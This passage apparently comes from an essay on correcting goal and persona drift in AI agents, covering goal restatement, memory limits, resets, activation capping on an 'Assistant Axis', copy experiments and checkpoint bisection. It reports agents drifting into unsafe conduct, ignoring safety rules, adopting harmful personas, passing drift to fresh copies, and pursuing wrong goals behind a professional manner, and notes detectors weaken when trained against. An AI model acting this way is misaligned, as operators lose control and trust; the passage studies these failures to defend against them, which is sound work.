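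Restating the goal is the easiest correction. Ding and colleagues inserted one exchange of about 78 tokens, after which nearly all the models scored close to the maximum again. But the model was told in this exchange that it had no aesthetic preferences, which is close to giving it the answers that the judge would score highly. In separate tests, the exchange raised compliance with strict formatting instructions by 8.1 percentage points, no more than an unrelated exchange with the same structure did. The interruption itself may therefore cause much of the improvement.

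More precise instructions also help some models. GPT-5-mini struggled to abandon another agent's investments, but did so consistently once the prompt stated that its budget included stocks the fund already held. Some apparent goal drift is therefore confusion about what the operator wanted.

Some agents behaved unsafely only when they had stored experience, so limiting memory can work well, but it also removes what the agent has learned. Summarising the record is not enough, since persona drift changed by an average of only 0.03 points across 169 occasions when software compressed a programming session.

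A reset clears the record completely and starts a fresh copy, which still needs to know the state of the task. The main weakness is that this information can pass on the drift. In the trading experiments, a model that had never drifted often began to drift after reading a drifting agent's record. It would be safer to give the new copy checked facts, such as which stocks the fund owns, without the old agent's reasons for buying them.

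Lu and colleagues instead intervened in the model's internal activity. They set a minimum position on the Assistant Axis, near the average for normal replies. When the activity fell below the minimum, their method moved it back up to that point, and otherwise left it alone. They applied this to several layers at once in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. It cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts designed to make the models adopt a harmful persona, without lowering their overall performance on four tests of ability.

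This anchor is one-sided and acts only when the model strays too far. It also depends on the usual assistant being a good one, since it would hold a badly trained assistant in place just as firmly. A model could also pursue the wrong goal while remaining a calm and professional assistant, and this axis might not reveal the problem.

Training a system against any such detector can weaken the detector, so developers should keep some tests out of training.

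### Copying, inspection and exact restoration

Psychologists who studied whether benevolence falls in orbit had 12 subjects. A developer can start 10,000 copies of an agent from the same point, give half a stressful record and half a dull one, and compare what they do. With 5,000 copies in each group, a difference between 2% and 3% in how many break a rule is probably not due to chance. But the copies all share one model's blind spots, and a larger sample doesn't help if the judges disagree about what counts as drift.

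Inspecting a model's internal activity provides evidence that doesn't depend on the model's honesty or self-knowledge. Nobody can measure how much a donor's brain has changed since she signed a pledge, but Lu and colleagues could compare a model's activity turn by turn. They could also change that activity and see whether the model's behaviour changed too, which is better evidence of a cause than a correlation is. So far, researchers can interpret only a small part of what they record. The main directions that separate one persona from another accounted for 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' activity during ordinary conversations.

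A developer can undo a change completely by restoring an exact saved version of the agent, provided that version was sound. The developer can also use saved versions to find out when the change happened. Suppose a company has saved 1,000 successive versions of an agent and discovers that the latest one ignores a safety rule the first one followed. If the fault remained once it appeared, the company could test the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contained the change, and so on, until it found the first faulty version in about ten tests. It could then look at what the agent had learned just before. If the change was gradual, there may be no single faulty version, and the company would have to decide how much change was too much.
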